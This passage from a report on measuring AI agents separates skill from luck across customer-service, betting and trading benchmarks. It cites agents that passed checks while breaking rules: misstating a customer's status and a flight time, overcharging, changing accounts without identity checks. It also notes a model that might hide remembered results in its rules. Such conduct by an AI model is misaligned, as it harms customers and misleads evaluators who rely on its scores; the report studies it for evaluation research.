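- it answered the customer's questions

| Model and domain | Successes | Successes without a breach | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
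| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking when all successes count, but lower when corrupt ones are excluded. GPT-5's retail pass^4 falls from 58% to 24% when all four successes must be clean, though 24% is still the highest such score for any model in either domain.

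Many of the breaches would have harmed a real customer or company. In one airline task, a customer falsely claimed to have Gold status. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but then handed the case to a human colleague with a note calling the customer a Gold member. Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. Mistral-Large-3 charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69. Other breaches were milder, such as transferring a customer to a colleague before answering a question.

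Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed a breach in 124. The judge therefore seldom raised false alarms on these runs. They didn't read the unflagged successes in the same way, so their check doesn't show how many breaches the judge missed. Missed breaches matter for the comparison between models because GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors'.

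A corrupt success usually comes from a gap in the checker rather than from luck. τ-bench mainly checks the final database, so an agent that invents departure times can pass as often as one that reads them correctly. Loopholes also depend on a gap in the checker, but in a corrupt success the agent did change or protect the right records.

But the manual review also found a plainly lucky success. A customer asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that couldn't be canceled under the airline's rules. GPT-5 refused, found another flight and offered to book it for $186. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message included the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking. The run passed because the database was unchanged, as the answer key required. With one more turn, GPT-5 would have made the booking, which the rules permit, and failed. The judge flagged the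 run partly because the promised booking never happened. The record justified that flag, although the fault lay with the simulator and the answer key. GPT-5 handled the ticket soundly, but it had made a mistake earlier by trying to transfer the customer, who had refused a transfer.

### Counting breaches or weighing them

The number of successes that count as corrupt depends heavily on which rules the tester includes. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, took the rules from the agents' instructions. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to turn these instructions into a checklist and judge the trajectory against it. They applied it to 424 runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on τ²-bench. Of the 58 Claude runs with a full outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

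Most of that figure comes from one minor rule in the agents' instructions, which bars them from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. AgentPex recorded Claude breaking this rule 449 times, in 128 of its 140 runs. Only 12 runs followed it, so at least 46 of the 58 full-score runs broke it. The published figures don't show how many of the 58 included a worse breach.

o4-mini never broke that rule, but in seven instances it changed a customer's account without first checking the customer's identity. GPT-4.1 and Claude never did this. Yet o4-mini had the best score for following the required workflow, 80.6 against 63.7 for GPT-4.1 and 59.2 for Claude. A company choosing an agent from these averages would have picked the only one that skipped identity checks.

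AgentPex tries to stop good marks on minor rules from hiding a serious failure. Its final score is

final score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

This protects against serious breaches only if the right rules are classed as critical. The critical group includes rules about what the agent writes, while rules about the order of steps, such as checking identity first, are in a group with less weight. One Claude run correctly cancelled two duplicate flights but scored 85 instead of 100 because of remarks such as telling the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense". Sharma and colleagues also note that one mistake can lose points under several headings. They checked only 15 of the judge's evaluations by hand. The judge had reported breaches in 13 of them, and all 13 reports were correct.

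Newer models also break process rules often. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 842 office and technical tasks, each with a written procedure to follow. Human experts revised the rules for the finished work and the process, and a language model judged whether each run met them.

| Model | Share of process rules met | Tasks with every completion rule met | Tasks with every process rule met |
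|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 40.9% | 27.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.7% | 36.8% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.1% | 12.6% | 2.4% |

Much of the drop from 87.9% to 27.7% comes from requiring the agent to meet every process rule on a task. The audited tasks had about eight process rules each, and an agent that meets each of eight unrelated rules 88% of the time will meet all of them 36% of the time. The last two columns also give a minimum rate of corrupt success. Opus 4.8 met every completion rule on 40.9% of tasks but every process rule on only 27.7%, so at least 32% of its complete successes must have broken a process rule. For Haiku 4.5 the minimum is 81%.

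### Whether the result sways the judge

The language models that judge trajectories in these studies have weaknesses too. Baron and Hershey found that people rate the same decision higher when it turns out well (section 1). A model with this bias would be of little use for finding lucky successes, because the good result would make a careless process look better.

In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested how model judges treat bad reasoning (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). They used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. An older model, GPT-4-Turbo, had rewritten the better answer so that its reasoning was nonsense but its result was still correct. A judge that reads the reasoning should then prefer the other answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the broken reasoning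 in 35 of 100 cases, after allowing for verdicts that change by chance. GPT-4o overlooked it in 1 of 100, and five models from 2026 overlooked it in 2 (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 10 (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

Current judges therefore usually notice absurd reasoning behind a correct answer. But the flaws were blatant (one "solution" finds the price of a magazine by counting the unicorn horns in a fairy tale), and the judge could compare the broken answer with a sound one. A judge of agents often has to find one unjustified step in a long trajectory, without a sound trajectory for comparison.

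The test also differs from Baron and Hershey's, which kept the decision the same and changed the result. Lukassen and colleagues kept the result the same and changed the reasoning, so their test shows whether judges pay attention to reasoning, but not whether a good result leads them to rate it higher. To measure outcome bias directly, a tester could show a judge the same trajectory twice, once marked as a pass and once as a failure. Replay would provide realistic material, because two continuations from the same state can end differently. The judge would rate only the steps before the split, so any difference in the ratings would have to come from what followed.

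Writing style swayed the 2026 judges more often than they missed broken reasoning. Rewriting one of the two answers in an emotional tone changed 29% to 38% of verdicts, although the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. Padding the better answer with redundant sentences changed 10% to 19%. Agents' trajectories contain a lot of explanation, so a judge may partly be scoring how an agent describes its work.

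### Hiding the result

The simplest protection against outcome bias is not to tell the judge whether the run passed. AgentPex largely does this by giving its judge the agent's instructions, the task and the trajectory, but not the hand-written answer key. The scores for what agents wrote were still higher on passing runs than on failed ones (70.2 against 56.9), so a judge without the answer key can detect some of the difference. Cao and colleagues instead gave their judge information from the answer key, which helps with some breaches. When the judge reported that an agent had taken an unnecessary or forbidden action, a separate comparison with the expected actions confirmed the report about 90% of the time.

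Even without the answer key, a judge can often tell the result from the trajectory. For example, a software agent's last action may be to run the tests, and the output may show that they all passed. Removing that step would also hide the fact that the agent checked its work. It is better to keep the action and mask only its output and the agent's closing claim of success.

Telling the judge to ignore the result is a weaker safeguard. Outcomes affected people's ratings even when the raters said outcomes shouldn't count (section 1). Lukassen and colleagues told their judges in the prompt not to let an answer's length influence them, but padding still changed the verdicts.

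Hiding the result from the judge also removes useful evidence, since a success can suggest that an apparent guess rested on knowledge the judge can't see (section 1). The tester can keep this evidence by asking for two scores. The judge first scores the process without knowing the result, and the tester records that score. The judge then learns the result and may revise the score, but has to name the step it now sees differently. If the judge raises its score for most successful runs but can't point to a reason in the trajectory, the tester should use the first score.

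## Simulated businesses, betting and trading

Some benchmarks give an agent money and score it by how much it has at the end. The agent may run a shop, bet on football or trade shares for hundreds of simulated days, but each run produces only one final balance. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early example, the agent runs a vending machine. Even models that usually made a profit had some runs that went badly wrong. A second version, released later that year, scores agents on their bank balance after a simulated year.

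Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-BENCH*, point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and can reward an agent's unrealistic promises, which would be a loophole. Their own simulator runs almost entirely on fixed rules. The agent manages a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. They ran 16 models three times each and ranked each model by its best run.

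| Agent | Bankruptcies | Final cash in the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.4 million |
| Script with fixed rules, no language model | – | $15.8 million |

Ranking by the best run favours agents that take big risks. An agent that makes $11.3 million one time in three and otherwise goes bankrupt has a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. If bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol's average is $3.8 million. The script beat every model, but its score was also selected, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of its rules and reported the best.

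Every model's runs also used the same seed, 42, so market research, for example, always discovered new customer groups in the same order. The results therefore show how well the models ran one company. Chen and colleagues could test whether the ranking holds for other companies by changing the seed.

### How gains and losses compound

A pass rate adds up separate results, but a bankroll multiplies them. If r₁ is the return in the first period, r₂ in the second and so on, the final balance is

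W_T = W₀ × (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + r_T)

Suppose a bettor with no skill starts with £100 and bets on 100 tosses of a fair coin at even odds, staking a fixed share of the current balance each time. The size of the stake makes a large difference to the results:

| Stake per toss | Mean final balance | Median final balance | Runs that end in profit | Final balance in the best 3% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
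| 5% | £100 | £88 | 38% | £240 or more |
| 20% | £100 | £13 | 14% | £749 or more |

The mean is £100 in both rows because the bets are fair. With 20% stakes, a few runs win enormous amounts and keep the mean at £100, while the typical run loses 87%. The average of five such runs depends heavily on whether they include one of these rare big winners. A bettor can also look much better or worse by changing the size of the stakes, with no change in skill at choosing bets.

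Bettors who do have an edge need a rule for how much to stake. The usual one is the Kelly criterion, which gives the fastest long-run growth:

f = [r × p − (1 − p)] / r

Here f is the share of the bankroll to stake, p is the probability of winning and r is the profit per pound staked if the bet wins. For a bet that pays £2 profit per pound and wins 40% of the time, f is (0.8 − 0.6)/2, or 10%.

The rule works only if p is right. If the bet really wins one time in three, the odds are fair and the bettor should stake nothing. A bettor who believes the chance is 40% and stakes 10% of the current bankroll on each of a hundred bets will typically finish with 39% of the starting bankroll. Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount to allow for errors in their estimates.

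### One football season

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find and use such an edge. Each agent bet throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season, which had 120 matchdays. The agents received decades of match results, detailed player statistics and real bookmakers' odds, and could write programs to forecast the matches. After each matchday they learned the results and could revise their approach. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so a bettor with no edge would lose about 5% of the money staked.

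Five models played the season five times each. The table gives their results as percentages of the starting bankroll. The log loss column compares the agents' forecasts with the bookmakers' odds on the bets the agents placed. The rubric score is a process score.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss above the market's | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 | 22.3% |
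| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 | 12.7% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made money, and 6 lost everything. The coin-tosser with 20% stakes would also make money in about 3 of 25 runs.

The environment required at least one bet per matchday but allowed stakes of a penny. An agent that bet a penny on each matchday would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220, or 0.5%, and would have beaten every model's average result. One GPT-5.4 run came close to this policy, placing penny bets on 60% of matchdays after finding that its forecasts were slightly worse than the market's. Grady and colleagues count this as good judgement, and it probably was, but an agent could easily top this ranking the same way without any skill at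 forecasting football.

The profitable GPT-5.4 run depended heavily on a bet on one match. The agent's balance had fallen far below its peak when it staked £8.64, or 8% of its bankroll, at odds of 10. The bet won and returned £86.40, which multiplied the balance by 1.72, whereas a loss would have multiplied it by 0.92. If the bet had lost and all later stakes had shrunk in proportion, the run would have finished about 28% down instead of 34% up.

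Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's five runs returned +33.7% and −63.6%, and the other three returned −100%. Anyone who saw only the +33.7% run would have thought Gemini one of the best bettors in the test. That was the only run in which Gemini retrained its forecasting program as results came in. It also had a bug that calculated stakes from a fixed £200 instead of the current balance, so its winnings didn't compound.

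Grady and colleagues take Gemini's results as a sign that retraining matters. Across all five models, fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, while runs that never adapted lost 70.0%. But several of the adaptive runs came from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which may have done better for other reasons. Even if retraining did cause Gemini's profit, Gemini retrained only one time in five, so a buyer should count most of that advantage as luck, as with the agent in section 6 that seldom chose the thorough software repair.

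Tests for differences between the models have a related problem. Grady and colleagues pooled the daily returns from each model's five runs and found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both differed significantly from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, but not from each other. They acknowledge that pooling understates the uncertainty, because it counts the same match in five runs as five separate pieces of evidence.

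The leading model has changed once. The first version, published in April 2026, covered eight models, according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026). Each model had three runs, and Claude did best with a loss of 11%, according to Webull's *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet*. After two more runs per model, GPT-5.4 was ahead. The current results cover models from early 2026, so they don't show how later models would do.

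### A score for betting strategy

Because luck has so much influence on the final balance, Grady and colleagues also scored how the agents worked. They consulted people who had worked at leading quantitative betting funds and wrote a rubric of 45 criteria worth 52 points. To keep the benchmark useful for longer, they published only four of the criteria:

- how the agent sizes its bets (two points for staking a fraction of the Kelly amount, one for the full amount)
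- whether its estimates of team strength change over time (up to two points)
- whether it treats newly promoted teams differently (one point)
- whether it corrects for patterns that appear by chance when it tests many ideas (one point)

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average rubric score, 26.5% of the available points, and Gemini had the lowest, 8.8%. A person who had two years' experience with football models and a week to prepare scored 73.1%. Gemini's low score is consistent with its mean return and is a reason to distrust its best run.

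Grady and colleagues report a moderate, statistically significant correlation between the rubric score and the return across all the runs. The five models also rank similarly by average score and by average return, but this is weak evidence on its own, since two random rankings of five models would agree at least this well about one time in 15.

Part of the correlation comes from how much the agents staked. The rubric gives points for cautious staking, and an agent without an edge loses less if it bets less, as the two rows of coin tosses show. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of those that scored 0 to 5. Grady and colleagues say the staking criteria are a likely reason. A rubric without those criteria would be a better test of whether sophisticated forecasting leads to better returns.

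Log loss comes closer to measuring forecasting alone. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. If a bettor stakes in proportion to its beliefs at fair odds, the average growth per bet in the logarithm of its bankroll equals the market's log loss minus its own. All five models had a higher log loss than the market, so they had no edge on the bets they chose. The models rank the same by log loss as by mean return, apart from a tie at the top. Because log loss is averaged over every bet, one lucky win at long odds affects it much less than it affects the final balance.

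Grady and colleagues also gave the rubric to Claude Opus 4.6 for three runs, telling it what a good strategy contains. Its score rose to 55.0%, from 29.5% in the comparison runs, and it lost only 0.7% on average. This is better evidence than the correlation, because it compares the same model with and without the advice. But a bettor who staked only pennies would have done about as well, and three runs of one season can't show whether Claude forecast better or just risked less.

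### More runs of the same season

Every KellyBench run used the 2023–24 season, so in the terms of section 2 the benchmark has several runs but only one draw of the environment. That season was unusual, with 3.28 goals per match against a historical average of 2.67, and 82 drawn matches against the usual 97. An agent that tended to bet against drawn matches would have had an advantage in every run, but not in an ordinary season.

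The experienced human's result shows that one season provides little evidence of skill. The human's strategy made 39 bets and returned 5.1%, but its own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money in a season. If season results follow a bell curve, its average profit would be about 0.31 standard deviations per season, and it would take about 43 seasons for the profit to reach two standard errors above zero. At roughly $2,000 per GPT-5.4 run, playing each of those seasons once would cost $86,000. A strategy that found more good bets per season would need fewer seasons.

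Models may also remember the results of old seasons. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but it still used its forecasting program's recommendation. Grady and colleagues told agents to follow a rule-based strategy and found no sign that any of them bet from memory. The agents' poor results support this. A more capable agent could hide its knowledge in its choice of rules, for example by leaving out the usual adjustment for draws because it remembered that the season had few. The researchers plan a live version of the test once models start to do well.

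### Factor exposure and alpha

Trading has the same problem of too little history, but finance has a standard way to remove some of the luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, applied it in November 2026 to a new benchmark, rta-bench-1. The agents traded 56 large American companies through three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. They started with $100,000, could hold up to ten shares at once, and made a decision every five trading days. Six small and mid-sized models from four companies made 91 runs in all.

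When the same model was run twice in the same period with different seeds, its returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The seed only determined which false names Wang gave the shares when hiding their identities. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by 5.4 points on average, although the software had also changed slightly between runs. So most of the variation probably comes from the models' own random choices.

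An average gap of 5.2 points between two runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. By the formula in section 2, detecting a true difference of 2 points between two models would take about 83 runs of each. Even then, the result would only show which model did better in that particular market. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, a difference that would take about five runs of each to detect.

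Much of what remains after averaging over runs isn't skill either. An agent that keeps half its money in shares will gain when the market rises and lose less than others when it falls, without choosing any share well. Factor exposure measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market or with a type of share, and alpha is the return that those exposures don't explain. Wang estimated both from each run's daily returns:

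return − safe return = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + noise

The safe return is the return on short-term US government debt. The market factor is the return of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, minus the safe return. The size factor is the return of small companies minus that of SPY, the growth factor is the return of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 minus that of SPY, and the momentum factor is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each β is the exposure to one of these factors.

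Suppose an agent earns 10% more than the safe return in a year when the market factor earns 12% and the growth factor earns 6%. If its exposures are 0.6 to the market, 0.3 to growth and zero to any other factor, they explain 7.2 + 1.8 = 9.0 points of its return. The remaining 1 point is its alpha. An investor could have earned the other 9 points by buying a suitable mix of funds.

The table shows average returns for some of the models when the shares' identities were hidden, with the annual alpha in brackets.

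| | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% (+3.5) | −3.7% (−3.0) | +0.9% (−8.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% (−1.6) | −8.4% (−8.9) | +13.7% (−9.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% (+1.8) | +0.4% (−0.5) | +25.4% (+3.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% (−8.7) | −1.6% (+2.7) | +10.6% (+7.7) |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

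In 2022 all six models beat SPY, but on average they held only 44% of their money in shares that year. A simple trend-following rule beat every agent in both 2026 and 2020. Wang split each run's return into parts and added up their sizes, ignoring whether each was a gain or a loss. In the median run, exposures made up 78% of that total.

The individual alphas look like noise, and none of the 91 was statistically significant. The largest in the table belongs to Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model that usually bought one share and held it.

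### Why a real alpha would be hard to see

The lack of significant results is weaker evidence than it sounds. A run had about a year of data, and its alpha typically had a standard error of 7.2% a year. An alpha of 3% a year would be valuable to an investor, but it is less than half of that standard error. An agent with a true alpha of 3% would reach t = 2, the usual threshold, in only about 6% of one-year tests, compared with about 2% for an agent with none. (The t value is the estimate divided by its standard error.)

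More years reduce the standard error in proportion to the square root of their number, n:

t = 3 / (7.2 / √n) = 2, so n = (2 × 7.2 / 3)² = 4.8² ≈ 23 years

Even then, the agent would have only an even chance of reaching the threshold, because its estimated alpha would be below 3% half the time. An 80% chance would take about 45 years. The same arithmetic shows what tests of other lengths could detect if their agents' returns were about as noisy:

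| Length of the test | Standard error of alpha, per year | Alpha needed to reach t = 2, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 21% | 42% |
| 50 trading days | 16% | 32% |
| 1 year | 7.2% | 14% |
| 5 years | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 23 years | 1.5% | 3% |

Repeating the same year helps separate skill from luck only if the runs make different choices, because runs that hold the same stocks also have the same luck with them.

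Averaging over different models and periods gives a stronger result. The mean alpha of the 91 runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which is hard to reconcile with a typical alpha of 3% for these models. The interval accounts for the dependence between runs of the same model in the same period, but the runs cover only three market periods. The result also doesn't show whether a larger model, or an agent with better data and tools, would do better.

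### Swapping in random shares

A year gives only one annual return, but an agent makes hundreds of decisions in that time. Wang therefore compared the agents with controls that made the same trades in different shares. For each purchase or sale, the test works like this:

1. Measure how the traded share performed relative to SPY over the next five trading days. A purchase gets credit if the share did better, and a sale if it did worse.
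2. Replace the share with a random other share from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction of the trade.
3. Do this for every decision in the run, average the results, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.
4. Find the agent's own average among the 1,000 random ones and express its position as a percentile.

Suppose an agent buys an oil company just before the oil price jumps. The purchase beats the market, but a random oil company would probably have risen too, so the test gives the agent little credit for its choice. An agent with no skill at choosing shares within a sector would score at the 50th percentile on average.

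The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that average would be about 3 points, so 54 is not clearly different from 50. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, whereas chance alone would put four or five in each group. Someone who looked only at the top seven runs could easily have reported them as evidence of skilled trading.

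When Wang instead swapped the shares in each run's whole portfolio 200 times, the agents averaged the 48th percentile when the replacements came from the same sector and the 55th when they came from any sector. This suggests that the agents' choice of sectors may have helped slightly, but their choice of shares within those sectors didn't.

The swap test uses many more observations than the annual return, but it covers only part of what a trader does. The control copies the agent's timing, so an agent that bought before every rise and sold before every fall could still score 50. Wang examined timing separately and found it poor. The agents had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February 2020, 14% at the low point in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

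Another control tested whether reading the news helped the agents. The five models that traded regularly tended to buy shares with positive headlines, and agents cited news as the reason for 29% of the baseline decisions. When Wang removed the headlines or gave each company another company's news, two of the models earned about as much as before. Their returns changed by −0.3 points without news (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7) and by −2.2 points with the wrong news (−5.3 to +1.1). The intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit. An investor who read the agents' explanations would have had little reason to suspect that the news might not matter.

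### Benchmarks that report profits

Wang notes that many published trading agents have beaten the market. Some of these results may come from loopholes instead of luck. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the test used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 0.07%. Companies often publish results after the market closes, so matching by date let the rule trade at a price set before the news came out. As with other loopholes, more runs wouldn't have exposed this one.

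Memory is another possible source of profit. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For dates after its training ended, the correlation was 0.25. The memory didn't seem to help in this case, since the model's forecasts were no better when it had the companies' names.

StockBench, a benchmark from 2025, avoids the memory problem by testing agents only on the months after their training ended, but this leaves a short sample from one market. In a four-month test with returns as noisy as those in rta-bench-1, an agent would need an alpha of about 25% a year to reach t = 2. StockBench can therefore show that an agent made money in those months, but it would almost certainly fail to detect a realistic amount of skill.

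Live tests rule out knowledge of the future. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had agents trade on live data, for 50 days according to Wang. In a six-week live test by the University of Hong Kong (HKU), Kimi K2.5 earned the highest return, but the university's summary calls the results a snapshot. Based on the table of test lengths, the 50-day test could detect only an alpha of about 32% a year or more, and the six-week test only about 42% or more. The HKU agents also used borrowed money to different degrees, which would make their returns noisier still.

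*When Agents Trade* (Qian, 2025) introduces a live benchmark meant to run indefinitely across several markets. Its evidence will improve with time, but developers usually replace a model long before anyone could collect 23 years of results. Comparing models over the same days is easier than measuring one model's alpha, but a model released next year can't join this year's comparison, and nobody can rerun the same days to see whether the winner would win again.

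### Alpha Arena

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the AI company Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* examines whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season, which began in October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 of real money each and the same instructions and data. The models traded cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days and could borrow to take positions up to 20 times their money, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the contest.

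Qwen3-Max won with a gain of 22%, and DeepSeek v3.1 gained about 5%. The other four lost heavily, though reports of their exact losses differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 31% according to Sina, but finished with $5,799, a loss of 42%, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The result depended on when the contest ended. Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, but lost most of the gain within days.

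This design could hardly have detected skill. If a trader holds positions worth five times its money in a coin whose price typically moves 3% a day, its balance moves about 15% a day, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 60% over 17 days. A gain of 22% is well within that range. Two winners out of six is also unremarkable, because if each of six unskilled traders had a one-in-three chance of finishing ahead, at least two would do so 65% of the time.

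The contest gives better evidence about trading habits than about profits, because an agent makes many trades even in 17 days. In the first season, Qwen traded only 43 times, while Gemini 2.5 Pro traded 238 times and paid fees on each trade. But these habits may not carry over to other conditions. In the next contest, Qwen made 1,418 trades in one account. Nof1 also found that small changes in the wording of the instructions could change the models' behaviour considerably.

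The next contest, Season 1.5, ran from 20 November to early December 2025 and had a better design. Eight models traded contracts linked to American technology shares under four conditions: standard rules, strict limits on losses, access to rivals' results, and maximum borrowing. This produced 32 results instead of six. Only six of the 32 were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money.

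Grok 4.20 did best, with a gain of 35% when it could see its rivals. The best of 32 results will be about two standard deviations above the average even if all the traders are equally good, so that figure alone is weak evidence of skill. Its gain of 12% across all four conditions is more informative because it includes the accounts that did worse. But the four accounts traded the same few shares over the same two weeks, so much of their luck may have been the same.

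Other contests show a similar gap between the winner and the rest. Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, compared 11 trading contests and found that at least one model made a profit in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that Moran considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that handing a language model money to trade alone is "not a thing yet".

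By late November 2026, the second season of Alpha Arena hadn't started. Sina reports that Nof1 plans longer contests and comparison accounts that buy and hold or follow a simple momentum rule. Those accounts would show how much of a model's return came from the market. Nof1 could learn more by running several copies of each model side by side to measure how much their results vary. It could also add accounts that trade at random with the same amount of borrowing. All these accounts would still trade in the same period, so Nof1 would need several separate contests to find out whether the same models keep winning.

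## When agents learn from lucky successes

Developers also use outcome scores to decide what agents should learn, so a lucky success can change an agent's later behaviour as well as its place on a leaderboard. The agent may write a lesson from the run and read it before later runs, or the developer may train a model on runs chosen because they passed.

### Lessons written after one run

ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents, has a model write a lesson after each run, using one instruction for successes and another for failures. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether such lessons let chance results influence the agent's next decision.

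The study used 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each has two tools that do the same job at the same cost. A log of several hundred runs shows that the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. The gap is always wide enough that one more result couldn't reverse the order. Each test had three steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run, in which an agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or hit a temporary error.
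2. A model read this run and wrote a lesson from it, following ReasoningBank's instructions.
3. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the previous result and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

The memory item was either the lesson or one of three controls: an irrelevant fact, the lesson from a run with the opposite result, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Every session included the log, so the lesson added no information about the tools. Nakayashiki ran the test on 11 models on 9 October 2026. The table shows how often, on average, the models chose the worse tool.

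| Previous run | Lesson from that run | Irrelevant fact | Lesson from the opposite result | Order to use the worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 15.0% |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 17.6% |
| Worse tool succeeded by chance | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.2% |

The main measure is how much more the previous result matters when the session includes the lesson instead of the irrelevant fact. For the better tool, it is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1), or 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6). For the worse tool, the mirror condition, it is 0.2 points (−0.1 to 0.5). A chance failure therefore turned some models away from a good tool, but a chance success hardly ever made them stick with a bad one.

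Nakayashiki published the hypotheses, code and analysis plan before the run. Under this plan, lessons were judged to carry luck if the main measure passed two statistical tests and the lesson led to more bad choices than either the irrelevant fact or the opposite lesson. A second verdict, "bounded below 0.10", meant the data ruled out an effect of 0.10 or more. In the plan, the averages over all models are the main results and single-model results are exploratory.

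After the better tool failed by chance, lessons carried the effect of that bad luck into later choices in 6 of the 11 models: Qwen 3.8 Max (+0.352), DeepSeek V4 Pro (+0.277), Mistral Large 4 (+0.166), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 (both +0.125), and Grok 4.7 (+0.105). The upper bound on the effect was below 0.10 for the other five (the three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), although Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small positive effects. In the mirror condition, the upper bound was below 0.10 for all 11 models. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to an effect there, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 tasks with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact.

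The wording of ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a run fails, the model must work out why and how to prevent a repeat, which assumes the decision was flawed. In one task, Qwen wrote that an agent should try the other backup tool as soon as the first one fails. In the next session, the agent applied this advice before anything had failed and started with the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, described another failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

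Some switches to the worse tool may have been reasonable. In half the tasks, the log included a note that failures were independent, and the effect was only +0.042. In the other half, where a session could reasonably suspect that the better tool was still down, the effect was +0.181. The lesson also mentioned the failure, so the session read about it twice. Nakayashiki had no control that repeated the description of the failure without giving advice, so the repetition may account for part of the effect.

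The mirror result is reassuring only for agents with a good record of past runs to consult. An agent that tried a method once and got lucky can't check what it learned against a log of several hundred runs.

Two changes to the instructions reduced the harm. Nakayashiki told the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the standard people in Baron and Hershey's experiments failed to apply. This lowered the rate of bad choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using one instruction for both results, and letting the writer say nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The study didn't test whether these changes stop agents from learning when a tool really has broken.

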